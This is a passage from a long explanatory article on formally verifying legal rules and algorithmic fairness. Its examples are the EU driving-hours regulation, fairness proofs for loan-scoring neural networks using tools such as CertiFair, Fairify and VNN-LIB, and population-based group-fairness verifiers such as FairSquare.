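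Other logics have durations built in. Metric temporal logic, for example, can use a single symbol to state that something happens between five and eight minutes from now. But the standard logics of this type can't limit *accumulated* time, as Article 6(2) does for a week's driving, which comes in many separate pieces. For one well-studied variant, checking time also grows exponentially with the largest number in the law, here 3,360 minutes. For some others, no algorithm can answer every question that engineers would ask about a system. Researchers developed these logics mainly to check every possible run of a machine, often with endless runs and continuous time, whereas an inspector has one finite record in whole minutes.

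### An automaton with stopwatches

Müller and Joosten propose a finite automaton with added stopwatches, which run in some states and pause in others. Their version of Regulation 561 has 12 states, including driving, break and several kinds of rest. For Article 6(1), one stopwatch runs only during driving, and the automaton checks it when the driver begins a daily rest. Up to nine hours, nothing happens. Between nine and ten hours, the automaton adds one to a counter, which returns to zero when the week changes. Above ten hours, it cannot continue, so it rejects the record. It also cannot leave a daily rest state with the counter at three.

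Since the counter goes up only when the driving ends, the Sunday shift counts against the week that begins on Monday. Müller and Joosten state this choice openly, but a reader who saw only the states and counters could easily miss it.

This automaton is compact and covers most of the regulation, though it leaves out the rules for trucks with two drivers. Müller and Joosten's bound on the time needed to check a record grows in proportion to the record's length, but it also includes a factor for the possible combinations of stopwatch values. With the regulation's actual limits, that factor is about $6 \times 10^{40}$. This is a worst case, and a real record would probably reach only a tiny share of the combinations. Still, Müller and Joosten doubt that a method with such a factor is practical, and they prove that a general method is unlikely to avoid this kind of growth. Existing tachograph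 programs avoid the problem because programmers wrote them for one particular law.

Questions about the law are harder still, because they concern all possible records. An official might ask whether any legal record has a driver in the cab for nine hours without a proper break. The bound for this kind of question has the factor cubed, which gives about $2 \times 10^{122}$. Müller and Joosten found such a record by hand. The driver alternates two minutes of driving with two minutes of rest 135 times, which takes nine hours. The driver would be exhausted, but the record is legal because it contains only four and a half hours of driving, and Article 7 requires a 45-minute break only after that much.

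### The rule as a formal text

Legislators could avoid leaving such choices to programmers by enacting the rule in a formal language. Guintchev and colleagues explored this idea in March 2025 with Gallina, the language of the Rocq Prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The core of their Article 6(1) is a single line:

```
is_weeklyDP w ==> all is_leq_10 w && count is_gt_9 w <= 2
```

Here `w` is a list of daily driving times in hours. If `w` is a proper list for one week, no entry may exceed 10 and at most two may exceed 9. The list 9, 10, 8, 10 passes, and 10, 8, 10, 10 fails. A team that has written the rule this way can use Rocq to prove that a program gives the right verdict for every possible list.

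The line does not specify which week's list the Sunday shift's ten hours belong in, so somebody has to decide that before the function runs. Guintchev and colleagues stress that the line is not the entire specification, and that definitions such as `is_weeklyDP` have to come first. An error in those definitions could be hard to notice, because the arrow `==>` means "if … then", and such a statement is true whenever its first part is false. If `is_weeklyDP` wrongly rejected lists that contain a Sunday night shift, the function would report that those drivers had complied, however long they drove.

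The same limit applies to a Spanish project with a budget of over €2.2 million, described by the University of Barcelona's foundation (FBG). The project aims to build tachograph software that rules out wrongful sanctions caused by bugs. Proofs can do that for a given specification, but a fine based on a disputed reading of Article 6(1) is not caused by a bug.

### Five legal principles

Guintchev and colleagues compare ordinary and formal language under five legal principles, using Article 6(1) as their example:

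| Principle | Law in ordinary language | Law in a formal language |
|---|---|---|
| Legality: authorities act on the basis of law | Fits existing practice, but leaves gaps for programmers to fill | Allows proof that software follows the law, but fits poorly with current institutions |
| Legal certainty: people can foresee the consequences of their actions | Familiar to citizens, but terms such as "daily" mislead them | Has one meaning, which most citizens cannot understand |
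| Prohibition of arbitrariness: decisions need a sufficient basis | Programmers settle ambiguities without giving reasons | Gives the same result for the same input |
| Motivation: authorities give reasons for decisions | Can supply reasons, which may not match what the software did | Describes how the software works, but does not justify a decision |
| Clarity: citizens can understand rules and decisions | Easy to read, though the software may remain opaque | Unreadable for most people, with data that are hard to retrieve |

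Drivers would benefit mainly from uniformity. Authorities across Europe buy different private programs to enforce the rule, and a formal text from the legislature would give them all the same specification. Guintchev and colleagues note that a driver who appeals now has to guess from the wording of the law how the software reached its result. With an official formal text and a proof that the software follows it, her lawyer would at least know which reading of the law the software applied.

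Guintchev and colleagues go too far when they conclude that software proved to match a formal specification is impartial. Ordinary tachograph software also gives the same result for the same input. The arbitrariness comes from someone choosing between readings without giving reasons, and a legislature that enacted a line of Gallina without explaining it would do the same. Unlike a software company, a legislature has the authority to choose, which makes its unexplained choice more lawful but still arbitrary.

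A driver who cannot read the formal text can no longer work out for herself what she may do. The European Labour Authority (2023) tells drivers that "only twice a week it can be extended to 10 hours". A driver can remember that sentence and apply it at the wheel, and it is correct for most shifts. She could not do the same with the Gallina version, which also depends on definitions elsewhere. To contest a fine, she would have to understand both the formula and thousands of minutes of data, possibly within a legal deadline.

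Publishing the formal text would also not give a driver access to the program. Guintchev and colleagues cite a Spanish dispute over BOSCO, software connected with a subsidy for electricity bills. The foundation Civio went to court over access to the source code. The first judgment came in 2021, and the case was still going on when Guintchev and colleagues wrote. Legal scholars disagreed publicly about whether the courts had decided correctly. The administration runs BOSCO itself. When a private company owns the program, as with tachograph software, intellectual property rights can make access even harder. The driver would then depend on a public body to check the proof and certify the program.

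Guintchev and colleagues do not recommend either language, and they leave out mixed approaches such as Catala. Legislators could settle the Sunday shift in ordinary language by adding a sentence, modelled on Article 8(9), stating that an extended driving time that falls in two weeks may count in either week but not in both. Formalisation is more useful for finding such gaps than for fixing them, because a programmer cannot finish the function without deciding which week the ten hours count towards. If a legislature enacted both an ordinary and a formal version, it would have to decide which one binds the driver when the two conflict.

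## Neural networks that score loan applicants: proofs that compare two people

The rule on driving hours gives programmers two sentences to formalise, but a lender that scores applicants with a neural network has no written rule for who gets a loan. A verifier therefore has no rule to compare the network with. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program sets the weights so that the outputs fit past cases, such as earlier borrowers who did or did not repay.

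A woman who is refused a loan can ask whether the lender would have approved a man with the same income, debts and savings. Her question is about individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar decisions. This requirement is a hyperproperty because it compares two runs of the same network, but unlike the rates in the COMPAS dispute, it needs no population model. Much of the research uses German Credit, a public dataset that describes 1,000 bank borrowers by 20 attributes each. The task is to predict whether each borrower is a good or a bad credit risk.

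### Two versions of the property

Write $x$ for the ordinary details on an application, $s$ for a protected attribute such as sex, and $f(x, s)$ for the decision. The simpler version of individual fairness requires that changing only the protected attribute never changes the decision:

$$f(x, s_1) = f(x, s_2) \text{ for all } x, s_1, s_2.$$

The other version also covers people who are merely similar. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, give each attribute $i$ a tolerance $\delta_i$. Writing $x$ and $x'$ for two complete applications, they require that

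$$\text{if } |x_i - x'_i| \le \delta_i \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } f(x) = f(x').$$

With a tolerance of zero for everything except sex, this becomes the attribute-only version.

The data can make it awkward to choose the protected attributes. Zhang and Sun (2025) point out in *Correct-By-Construction* that German Credit has a single field for "personal status and sex", with values such as "male, single" and "female, divorced/separated/married". If the lender has to prove that this field never affects a decision, it also can't treat single and married men differently. The lender may not want that restriction, but it can't separate sex from marital status without better data.

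The tolerances are harder to choose. Suppose a lender treats incomes within 500 of each other as similar. An applicant with 30,000 must then get the same decision as one with 30,500, who must get the same decision as one with 31,000, and so on. This chain extends to every income, so a network that satisfies the property cannot use income at all. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, note that a rule of this kind forces a network to give every input the same output. They suggest limiting how much the score may differ between similar inputs, or adding an extra answer for inputs close to the boundary between two decisions.

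Another option is to exempt uncertain decisions. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) applies the property only where the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, arguing that low-confidence outputs often play no part in real decisions. This breaks the chain, but it exempts the applicants near the cut-off, for whom a small bias is most likely to decide the outcome. A lender that relies on this version should therefore guarantee that a person reviews every low-confidence case.

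The attribute-only version avoids this problem with tolerances, but a network can pass it too easily. It holds exactly when the decision never depends on $s$, so a lender can satisfy it by deleting the field. Boetius and Leue call it "overly simplistic" for this reason. Khedr and Shoukry observe that other attributes often reveal the missing one. Suppose a network has no field for sex but refuses everyone who has spent more than a year out of work, most of whom are mothers. Two applications that differ only in sex are then the same input, so the proof succeeds immediately.

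The lender could add career breaks to the protected attributes, but only if someone suspects that they are a proxy, as with past spending in the health-care score. Someone also has to decide that career breaks should not count even if they help predict repayment.

### What VNN-LIB 1.0 can ask

VNN-LIB is the standard language for writing the properties that neural network verifiers check, including those in the annual VNN-COMP competition. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), version 1.0 in effect accepts only statements that if each input of a network lies between given bounds, then each output lies between given bounds. The statement can also say that one output is lower than certain others. Variables beginning with X stand for inputs, and those beginning with Y stand for outputs.

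This form suits *local robustness*, the requirement that small changes to a known input leave the decision the same. Suppose a network approves an applicant whose income is 0.30 and whose debt is 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a score above zero means approval. The query describes a counterexample:

```
(assert (and (>= X0 0.29) (<= X0 0.31)))
(assert (and (>= X1 0.49) (<= X1 0.51)))
(assert (<= Y0 0.0))
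```

The verifier looks for values that make all three lines true. If none exist, everyone whose income and debt are within 0.01 of hers also gets approval. Researchers concentrated on this property because they could state it without describing the correct output for every image or text.

The query works because the decision on the known applicant is fixed in advance, so the verifier can judge every other input on its own. If a refused woman asks whether a man with the same details would also have been refused, her decision is already known too, and the lender can answer without a verifier by running the network again with one field changed. A verifier is needed when the guarantee has to cover everyone who might apply. In that case, neither applicant's decision is known beforehand, and version 1.0 has no variable for the second applicant's score.

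Checking only the neighbourhoods of known applicants is a poor substitute for comparing all possible pairs. Khedr and Shoukry trained networks on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. With a tolerance of 0.03, they found no violation near any person in the training data. But when they divided the input space into parts and compared all possible pairs, only 66 percent of the parts were free of violations. With a tolerance of 0.02, 89 percent of the people in the training data had no violation near them, and 7 percent of the parts were free of violations.

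### Two copies in one network

Researchers got around the restriction by merging two copies of the network into a larger one. In this *product network*, the first copy receives applicant $x$ and the second receives $x'$. If $W$ is the table of weights in one layer, the corresponding layer of the product network is

$$\begin{pmatrix} W & 0 \\ 0 & W \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ x' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} Wx \\ Wx' \end{pmatrix}.$$

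The zeros keep the two calculations apart. An extra layer at the end computes the difference between the two decisions, which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't, so the two applicants can be compared by checking a single output.

The specification also has to define which pairs the verifier considers. Boetius and Leue do this by putting a small network with fixed weights in front of the model. For a loan model with fields for income, debt and sex, this network would take one income and one debt and produce two applications, one with sex set to 0 and one with sex set to 1. Another small network at the end outputs a negative number if the decisions differ. The property then needs only bounds on the combined network's inputs and output, which version 1.0 can express. Boetius and Leue proved that checking these bounds is equivalent to checking the original property, but left experiments for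 later.

Merging two copies of a network makes it harder to verify. Most of these networks consist of neurons that add up weighted inputs and pass on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Each neuron therefore has two cases, and $n$ neurons can produce up to $2^n$ combinations. That is about a million for a network of twenty neurons, and about a trillion for two copies with forty neurons in total. These are worst-case counts, since verifiers dismiss many combinations at once, but the work still much more than doubles.

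In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) add two objections. First, a verifier given only one large network cannot detect that the halves are identical, so it cannot reuse results about one half for the other. Second, the proof is about a merged file that the lender never runs. If the program that merges the copies introduces an error, the proof may not apply to the network that scores applicants.

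### Proofs and counterexamples in practice

Khedr and Shoukry's tool, CertiFair, gives the product network to an existing verifier, PeregriNN. To avoid going through every combination, PeregriNN first replaces each neuron with a looser version that is easier to analyse. For example, if a neuron's sum can range from −1 to 1, the real neuron outputs 0 at a sum of 0, but the looser version may output anything from 0 to 0.5. If the looser network has no counterexample, the real one has none either. If a counterexample appears, the tool refines the approximation until it either confirms the counterexample or rules it out.

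CertiFair can also train networks to be fairer. During training it adds a penalty based on the largest possible gap between the scores of two applicants. Khedr and Shoukry tested this on four datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, or 30 for German Credit. For the attribute-only property, the results were:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fair training | Certified parts, ordinary training | Certified parts, fair training |
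|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 97.9% |
| German Credit | 75.3% | 72.7% | 14.8% | 92.6% |
| COMPAS | 68.3% | 65.1% | 47.2% | 100% |
| Law School | 87.6% | 84.9% | 34.2% | 70.1% |

The certified percentages count parts of the input space, not people. Each part is one combination of categories, such as a particular occupation and marital status, and may describe thousands of applicants or none. The lender could also have reached 100 percent on this property by deleting the protected field.

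With the similarity version, the certified share on Adult rose from 6 to 100 percent, while accuracy fell by only about two points. But the chain argument applies here too. If the proof covers every numerical value in a part, everyone in that part must get the same prediction, whatever their age or working hours. A loan network with such a certificate could not use income to distinguish between applicants in the same categories, a kind of fairness the lender's customers might not want.

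A network can also satisfy a fairness property by giving almost everyone the same answer, just as a benefit program can satisfy the threshold property by paying nobody. Khedr and Shoukry therefore reported how often each network gave the positive answer. On the Law School data, training for the similarity version cut the share of positive answers from 22 to 9 percent. A lender would need a further property to rule out networks that pass by refusing almost everyone, such as a minimum approval rate, which requires a population model.

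CertiFair trained its own networks, while *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) collected 25 that other people had already built, 16 of them from the data science site Kaggle. These 25 networks had between 10 and 318 neurons and used Adult, German Credit or data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. When *Fairify* gave the attribute-only property directly to a general-purpose solver, the solver reached an answer for only one network within 30 hours.

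The tool Fairify divides the possible applicants into groups and simplifies the network separately for each. If a neuron's sum can never be positive for applicants in a certain age range, for example, the tool removes that neuron before checking the group. Fairify found counterexamples for 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes and for three more when given an hour. It could not settle the remaining three, so it proved none of the 25 fair.

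Showing that a network is unfair is easier than proving it fair, because one pair of applicants is enough. Fairify found a violation in the 318-neuron network within half an hour, but could not reach a verdict on a network of only 40 neurons in an hour. Networks that fail the property can also differ greatly in how many groups of applicants have violations. Fairify checked all 201 groups for two of the German Credit networks, which had 23 and 24 neurons, with sex as the protected attribute. It found violations in 195 groups for the first network and in only two for the second.

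Some counterexamples are also implausible, like a pair of 89-year-olds who each work 59 hours a week and differ only in race. Biswas and Rajan let users restrict the check to a chosen group, such as salespeople with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week. This removes odd cases, but the proof then doesn't cover anyone outside the group.

### Fairness during training, and models made of trees

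Since Fairify proved none of the 25 networks fair, a developer might prefer to start with a fair network and keep it fair during training. A network with all its weights at zero is fair but useless, because it gives everyone the same answer. Zhang and Sun begin with random weights very close to zero and use Fairify to confirm that the network is fair. The proof took 2.3 minutes on German Credit and also succeeded on five other datasets. These proofs appear to cover the starting networks, not the trained ones.

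One training method uses *randomised response*, a technique in which some of the recorded answers are random. In some examples, the training program replaces the borrower's recorded sex with a different value, with a probability chosen so that the effects of sex on the weights cancel out on average. In experiments, the method produced models that tested as accurate and fair, and it used much less computation than training methods that run a verifier throughout.

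Zhang and Sun's central theorem is weaker than the guarantee they claim, which would make a final check unnecessary. The theorem establishes that, under certain conditions, a network "is expected to be" fair after an update. The argument relies on averages and on an approximation for small updates, and a single training run can deviate from the average. A lender that wants a proof about the network it will use should still run a verifier on the final weights.

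Many lenders may not need a neural network. According to Zhao and colleagues, practitioners often prefer *tree ensembles* for data in tables. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is at least 300, and outputs a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. In their example, three trees score a loan applicant with an income of 500, race category 1 and an age of 40. The trees give 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72, and a standard formula turns the total of 2.27 into a confidence of 0.91 that she is eligible.

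Everyone who gives the same answers to all the trees' questions gets the same result, so the trees divide the possible applicants into boxes. Zhao and colleagues' tool, BoxQTE, compares pairs of boxes instead of pairs of people. It computes lower and upper bounds on the share of inputs that the model treats fairly, and these bounds are valid no matter when the user stops the tool. Suppose 1,000 applications are possible and the model is confident about 800. If the tool has examined 600 of those 800 and found that 60 belong to an unfair pair, the model treats between 540 and 740 of the 800 fairly, or 67.5 to 92.5 percent.

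A range like this gives a developer much more information than a single counterexample. It would immediately distinguish the German Credit network that failed in 195 groups from the one that failed in two. But it gives every possible application equal weight, including those from the 89-year-olds, so it doesn't measure the share of actual applicants whom the lender treats fairly. The number of boxes can also become very large. Zhao and colleagues tested ensembles of 50 trees, each up to three questions deep. Such an ensemble has up to $8^{50}$ combinations of paths, although most are self-contradictory.

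### Writing the comparison directly

CAISAR, a platform from the French research institute CEA List, lets a user write properties that use "for all" and "there exists" and refer to several networks. It translates these properties for nine existing tools. Where a tool accepts only one network, CAISAR builds the merged network automatically, so the user can state the two-applicant property in a few readable lines.

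The translation doesn't make the proof easier. Alberti and colleagues tried to verify a property that requires two networks' outputs to differ by at most 0.125 when given the same five inputs. Every verifier ran out of time. The tool Marabou could not read merged networks because it did not support an operation that joins lists of numbers.

In May 2026, Roy and colleagues published the foundations of VNN-LIB 2.0, which can refer to several networks without merging them. A lender's query for the attribute-only property could look like this, for a network that takes income, debt and sex:

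```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network first
  (declare-input A real [1,3])
  (declare-output S real [1,1]))

(declare-network second
  (equal-to first)
  (declare-input B real [1,3])
  (declare-output T real [1,1]))

(assert (and (>= A[0,0] 0.0) (<= A[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[0,1] 0.0) (<= A[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (== A[0,0] B[0,0]))
(assert (== A[0,1] B[0,1]))
(assert (== A[0,2] 0.0))
(assert (== B[0,2] 1.0))
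(assert (or (and (>= S[0,0] 0.0) (< T[0,0] 0.0))
            (and (< S[0,0] 0.0) (>= T[0,0] 0.0))))
```

The opening line gives the language version. The first declaration introduces a network whose input A is a row of three numbers and whose output S is a single score. The second introduces another applicant, B, with score T, and `equal-to` specifies that the same network file produces both scores. `real` means that the verifier treats all the numbers as exact.

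The assertions describe a counterexample. Positions count from zero, so A[0,0] is the first applicant's income, A[0,1] is that applicant's debt and A[0,2] is their sex. The first two assertions keep income and debt between 0 and 1. The next two give both applicants the same income and debt, and the two after that give them different sexes. The last assertion requires the network to approve one of them, with a score of zero or more, and refuse the other. If no values satisfy all the assertions, the network has the property.

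To allow a tolerance of 0.01 in income, the lender would replace the line that equates the incomes with these two:

```
(assert (<= (- A[0,0] B[0,0]) 0.01))
(assert (<= (- B[0,0] A[0,0]) 0.01))
```

`equal-to` lets a verifier reuse results about one copy for the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to improve efficiency drastically. They also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs, to rule out internal contradictions. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants.

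A lender can now write a query comparing two applicants in a standard form, but a given verifier may not support it. Developers can switch to version 2.0 of the standard gradually, by first declaring that their tool accepts only single-network queries. Roy and colleagues reported that several leading teams had committed to the new standard and that VNN-COMP 2026 would use it.

### The verified network and the one that runs

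The user supplies the network file when starting the verifier instead of naming it in the query above, so that engineers can re-export a network without rewriting the query. A certificate that contains only the query therefore proves nothing about a particular lender's system. It must also identify the file and the version of the file format, which people sometimes fail to record.

A proof about `real` numbers may also not hold on the lender's computer, because computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each step, while many verifiers treat the arithmetic as exact. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 0.3 and then subtracting it gives 0.30000000000000004. Suppose one part of a network adds 0.1 to women's scores and a later part subtracts it. Sex makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but on the lender's computer a woman could score 0.30000000000000004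 where a man with the same details scores 0.3. A lender that approves scores above 0.3 would then approve only the woman.

Version 2.0 still allows this error, but an author must accept it explicitly by writing `real`, which permits the verifier to ignore rounding. A type such as `float32` requires a proof about the rounded arithmetic, which many current tools can't provide.

A larger error can come from scaling. Networks usually work with numbers in a small range, so separate code first converts an income in euros, and the proof normally starts after that conversion. Suppose the code divides incomes by 200,000, so a tolerance of 0.01 means €2,000. If a programmer later changes the divisor to 100,000, the same proof covers differences of only €1,000. An income of €150,000 now becomes 1.5, outside the range that the verifier checked, so even the attribute-only proof no longer covers an applicant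 who earns that much.

CAISAR can include the conversion in the network it sends to the verifier. Alberti and colleagues tested this on ten standard properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The verifier PyRAT settled six without the conversion but only two with it, because the added steps slowed it down. Another tool reported counterexamples to three properties that have none. The team could see the error because CAISAR had run several tools on the same properties, a check that a lender with only one verifier would not have.

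When Fairify can't reach a verdict on a group of applicants in time, it may also remove neurons that stayed inactive in 1,000 simulated cases but could become active in others. The proof then covers the reduced network, not the original, so it wouldn't apply if a lender kept the original because it was already in use. Biswas and Rajan suggest that the developer deploy the reduced network instead.

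### Recourse: a way to change the answer

A refused applicant may care less about an imaginary man with her details than about what she can do next. Recourse is her ability to change the decision by a change within her power, such as paying off a debt. Let $A(x)$ be the set of applications that a person with application $x$ could submit after such changes, and let a score of zero or more mean approval. The lender would have to prove that

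$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } f(x) < 0, \text{ there exists } x' \in A(x) \text{ with } f(x') \ge 0.$$

A counterexample is a refused applicant for whom *every* feasible change fails. A VNN-LIB query can only be used to check whether some values satisfy all its assertions. The grammar of version 2.0 has arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or", but no way to write "for every" inside a query, so no single query can state this property in general. CAISAR's language has both "for every" and "there exists", but Alberti and colleagues note that it does not directly support formulas that alternate between them. The VNN-LIB grammar has no probabilities either, so a lender can't use it to require that 90 percent of refused applicants have recourse.

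This difficulty doesn't arise for a single refused applicant, because her details are fixed and the verifier only has to check whether some feasible change would win approval. If income and age must stay the same while debt may fall by up to 0.2, even version 1.0 can express this as bounds on the inputs. The applicant gets either a concrete target or a proof that no permitted change would help, and she could use that proof in a complaint. If the fields she can change take only a few whole-number values, the lender doesn't need a verifier, because a program can try every combination.

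A lender could also name the changes in advance and promise, for example, that every refused applicant can win approval by either reducing her debt by 0.1 or raising her savings by 0.1. Checking this promise requires three copies of the network, one for the original application and one for each change. The verifier searches for an applicant whom all three copies refuse. If none exists, the promise holds for every applicant in the range covered. If the verifier finds one, neither change works for her, although some other change might. Each additional option requires another copy, which adds to the difficulty already present with two.

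*Monotonicity*, a weaker guarantee that needs only two copies of the network, requires that the score never fall when savings rise and everything else stays the same. Like the no-loss property of the benefit program, it ensures that an applicant's effort doesn't count against her. But a network that refuses everyone is also monotonic, so the property doesn't guarantee that her effort will ever get her a loan.

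None of these queries can establish what an applicant is able to do. If $A(x)$ includes doubling her income within a month, the lender can prove that everyone has recourse even if she has no realistic way to get the loan.

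## A hiring program and a lender: properties that depend on who applies and when

Without knowing who will apply, a lender can prove that its network treats a man and a woman alike if their other details are the same. To prove that the network approves men and women at similar rates, the lender needs a model of the applicant population, which VNN-LIB cannot express because it has no probabilities. Researchers have therefore built separate verifiers for group fairness. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) explains one of them with a small hiring program.

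### A program that never sees ethnicity

The program receives two numbers about each applicant: the rank $c$ of her college, where 1 is the best, and her years of work experience $y$. It hires her if

$$c \le 5 \quad \text{or} \quad y - c > -5.$$

A graduate of the 20th-ranked college therefore needs more than 15 years of experience.

The population model is a short program that generates imaginary applicants at random. It draws college ranks from a normal distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, and experience from one with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. It also draws a number to represent ethnicity, and the roughly 16 percent of applicants whose number is above a cut-off form the minority. The model adds five places to their college rank and changes nothing else about them.

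The property compares the two hiring rates:

$$\frac{P(\text{hire} \mid \text{minority})}{P(\text{hire} \mid \text{majority})} > 1 - \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ this becomes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators use to spot possible discrimination in hiring.

An applicant passes the experience test when $y - c$ is above −5. For majority applicants, $y - c$ has a mean of −15 and a standard deviation of about 11.2, so about 18.6 percent pass. For minority applicants, the mean is −20, and only 9.0 percent pass. The top-five rule adds almost nobody, because a top-five graduate with any experience also passes the experience test. The ratio of the minority rate to the majority rate is 0.48, far below four fifths.

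The same program easily passes the attribute-only version of individual fairness from the loan example, because it never receives ethnicity. The gap comes entirely from the population model's assumption about college rank, and changing that assumption changes the verdict:

| Minority's disadvantage in college rank | Minority applicants hired | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 1.00 | Passes |
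| 1 place | 16.3% | 0.88 | Passes |
| 2 places | 14.2% | 0.76 | Fails |
| 5 places | 9.0% | 0.48 | Fails |

### Turning a ratio into a volume

This program is small enough to calculate these rates by hand. For larger programs, Albarghouthi and colleagues built a verifier called FairSquare, which calculates probabilities as volumes. Each possible applicant is a point in a space whose three dimensions are ethnicity, college rank and experience. The majority applicants whom the program hires fill a flat-sided region of that space. The probability that an applicant is in the majority and is hired is the volume of that region, with more weight on the parts where the population model puts more people.

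One of those sides is slanted, because the program subtracts rank from experience, and this makes the volume hard to compute. A box with straight edges is much easier, since its probability is just the product of one probability per dimension. FairSquare therefore asks a logic solver for boxes that lie entirely inside the region and adds them up. Three such boxes could be:

| Applicants in the box, all of them hired | Share of the majority |
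|---|---|
| Rank 15 or better, more than 10 years of experience | 7.9% |
| Rank 10 or better, 5 to 10 years | 2.3% |
| Rank between 15 and 20, more than 15 years | 2.4% |

Together they prove that the program hires at least 12.6 percent of majority applicants. FairSquare gets an upper bound by filling the region of refused applicants in the same way. For example, the program refuses everyone with a rank worse than 20 and at most 15 years of experience. That box holds 58.2 percent of the majority, so the majority hiring rate is at most 41.8 percent. More boxes bring the two bounds closer together, and FairSquare stops when they are tight enough to decide whether the ratio meets the required threshold. Anyone with the list of boxes can check the result by confirming that each lies in the right region and adding up the volumes again.

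The boxes never quite fill the space along the slanted side, so each gain in precision takes more and smaller boxes. Every additional random attribute adds a dimension. Computing such volumes exactly is one of a class of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. The running time also depends on how close the ratio is to the threshold. At a ratio of 0.48, loose bounds are enough to show that the program fails. If the minority's disadvantage were about 1.7 places, the ratio would be almost exactly at the 0.8 threshold, and FairSquare could keep adding boxes for a very long time without reaching an answer.

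Albarghouthi and colleagues used FairSquare on decision trees, linear classifiers and simple neural networks trained on real datasets. Exact methods may be able to handle larger models as solvers improve. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) cite thousandfold to millionfold speed-ups since the early 2000s for one important type of solver, but they still list scale as a major challenge.

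Justicia, a verifier that Ghosh, Basu and Meel published in 2021, replaces the geometry with *stochastic satisfiability*. An ordinary satisfiability solver looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true. In the stochastic version, some of the variables are random with known probabilities, and the solver computes the probability that the formula is true. This suits a decision tree, which uses only yes-or-no tests, such as whether an applicant has more than ten years of experience. It suits the hiring program less well, because ranks and years would first have to be sorted into bands, and two applicants in the same bands can get different decisions. The standard form of the problem also assumes that the random variables are independent, so representing applicants whose rank and experience are correlated takes extra work.

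Another approach gives up certainty. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) relies on inequalities that limit how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. Such a verifier draws simulated applicants from the population model, runs the program on them and counts how many are hired. By a standard inequality, about 73,000 draws are enough to estimate a group's hiring rate to within one percentage point, with a one-in-a-million chance of a larger error. That number is the same for a two-line program and a huge neural network. But this method doesn't produce a list of boxes that an outsider can check, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many draws.

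### Who should supply the population

All these verifiers take the population model as given, so whoever writes it can decide the result. A vendor who assumes a disadvantage of one place can validly prove that the hiring program passes, and a critic who assumes two places can validly prove that it fails.

Albarghouthi and colleagues suggest that a government agency could publish a population model, perhaps based on census data, and require organisations to measure their programs against it. This would stop vendors from choosing a convenient population and would make their results comparable. Applicants and their advocates could also inspect the model and object to it.

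However, a hiring program evaluates only applicants, not all the residents a census describes. Suppose a firm uses the same program for a senior post, whose applicants average 30 years of experience instead of 10. The program then hires 81 percent of majority applicants and 67 percent of minority applicants, a ratio of 0.83. The firm passes even with the full five-place disadvantage, because most applicants now qualify.

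People also choose whether to apply. If half of the minority applicants whom the original program would refuse hear about its record and don't apply, it hires 16.5 percent of the minority applicants who remain. The ratio rises to 0.89, although the program has not changed and hires no more minority applicants than before. A verifier that used an accurate model of this applicant pool would approve a program that passes only because it discouraged people from applying.

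The model also has to describe every input the program uses. National statistics may cover education and years of work, but a census would not normally record the rank of each person's college. Someone would have to combine several sources and make assumptions about how they fit together. Even the small model above is unrealistic, since it gives about 2 percent of applicants negative years of experience.

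A single published model could therefore give false confidence. Wing's suggestion that a property should hold for a range of similar populations works better here, because the verifier can report where the program stops passing. A regulator can compare real applications with a claim such as "The program meets the four-fifths rule if the minority's average college rank is at most 1.6 places worse and nothing else differs," which she could not do with a statement that the program is fair.

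Albarghouthi and colleagues were also working on a way to find the smallest change that makes an unfair program fair. In this example, the firm could relax the experience test from −5 to −24. It would then hire 79 percent of the majority and 64 percent of the minority, a ratio of 0.81. Or it could hire on experience alone, which gives a ratio of 1 because experience has the same distribution in both groups in the model. The firm would have to decide whether college rank predicts performance well enough to justify its effect on the ratio.

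### Equal approvals that lower a group's scores

A population model describes applicants at one moment, but decisions change their later circumstances. A loan can pay for training that leads to a better job, or it can end in default and damage the borrower's credit. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies whether fairness requirements help disadvantaged groups once such effects are considered.

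In their model, a bank makes a profit on each loan that a borrower repays and a larger loss on each default. The borrower's credit score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults. The bank chooses whom to approve to maximise its profit, subject to any fairness requirement. Liu and colleagues then calculate the average change in score over each group, counting refused applicants' scores as unchanged.

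Here is an invented case that follows their formulas. A repaid loan earns the bank 100 and a default costs it 400. Repayment adds 50 points to the borrower's score and default removes 100. The bank has 900 applicants from a large group and 100 from a small one:

| Chance of repaying | Large group | Small group | Bank's average profit per loan | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 630 | 20 | +50 | +35 |
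| 70% | 0 | 20 | −50 | +5 |
| 40% | 270 | 60 | −200 | −40 |

With no fairness requirement, the bank approves only applicants with a 90 percent chance of repaying, who make up 70 percent of the large group and 20 percent of the small one. The small group's average score rises by 7 points.

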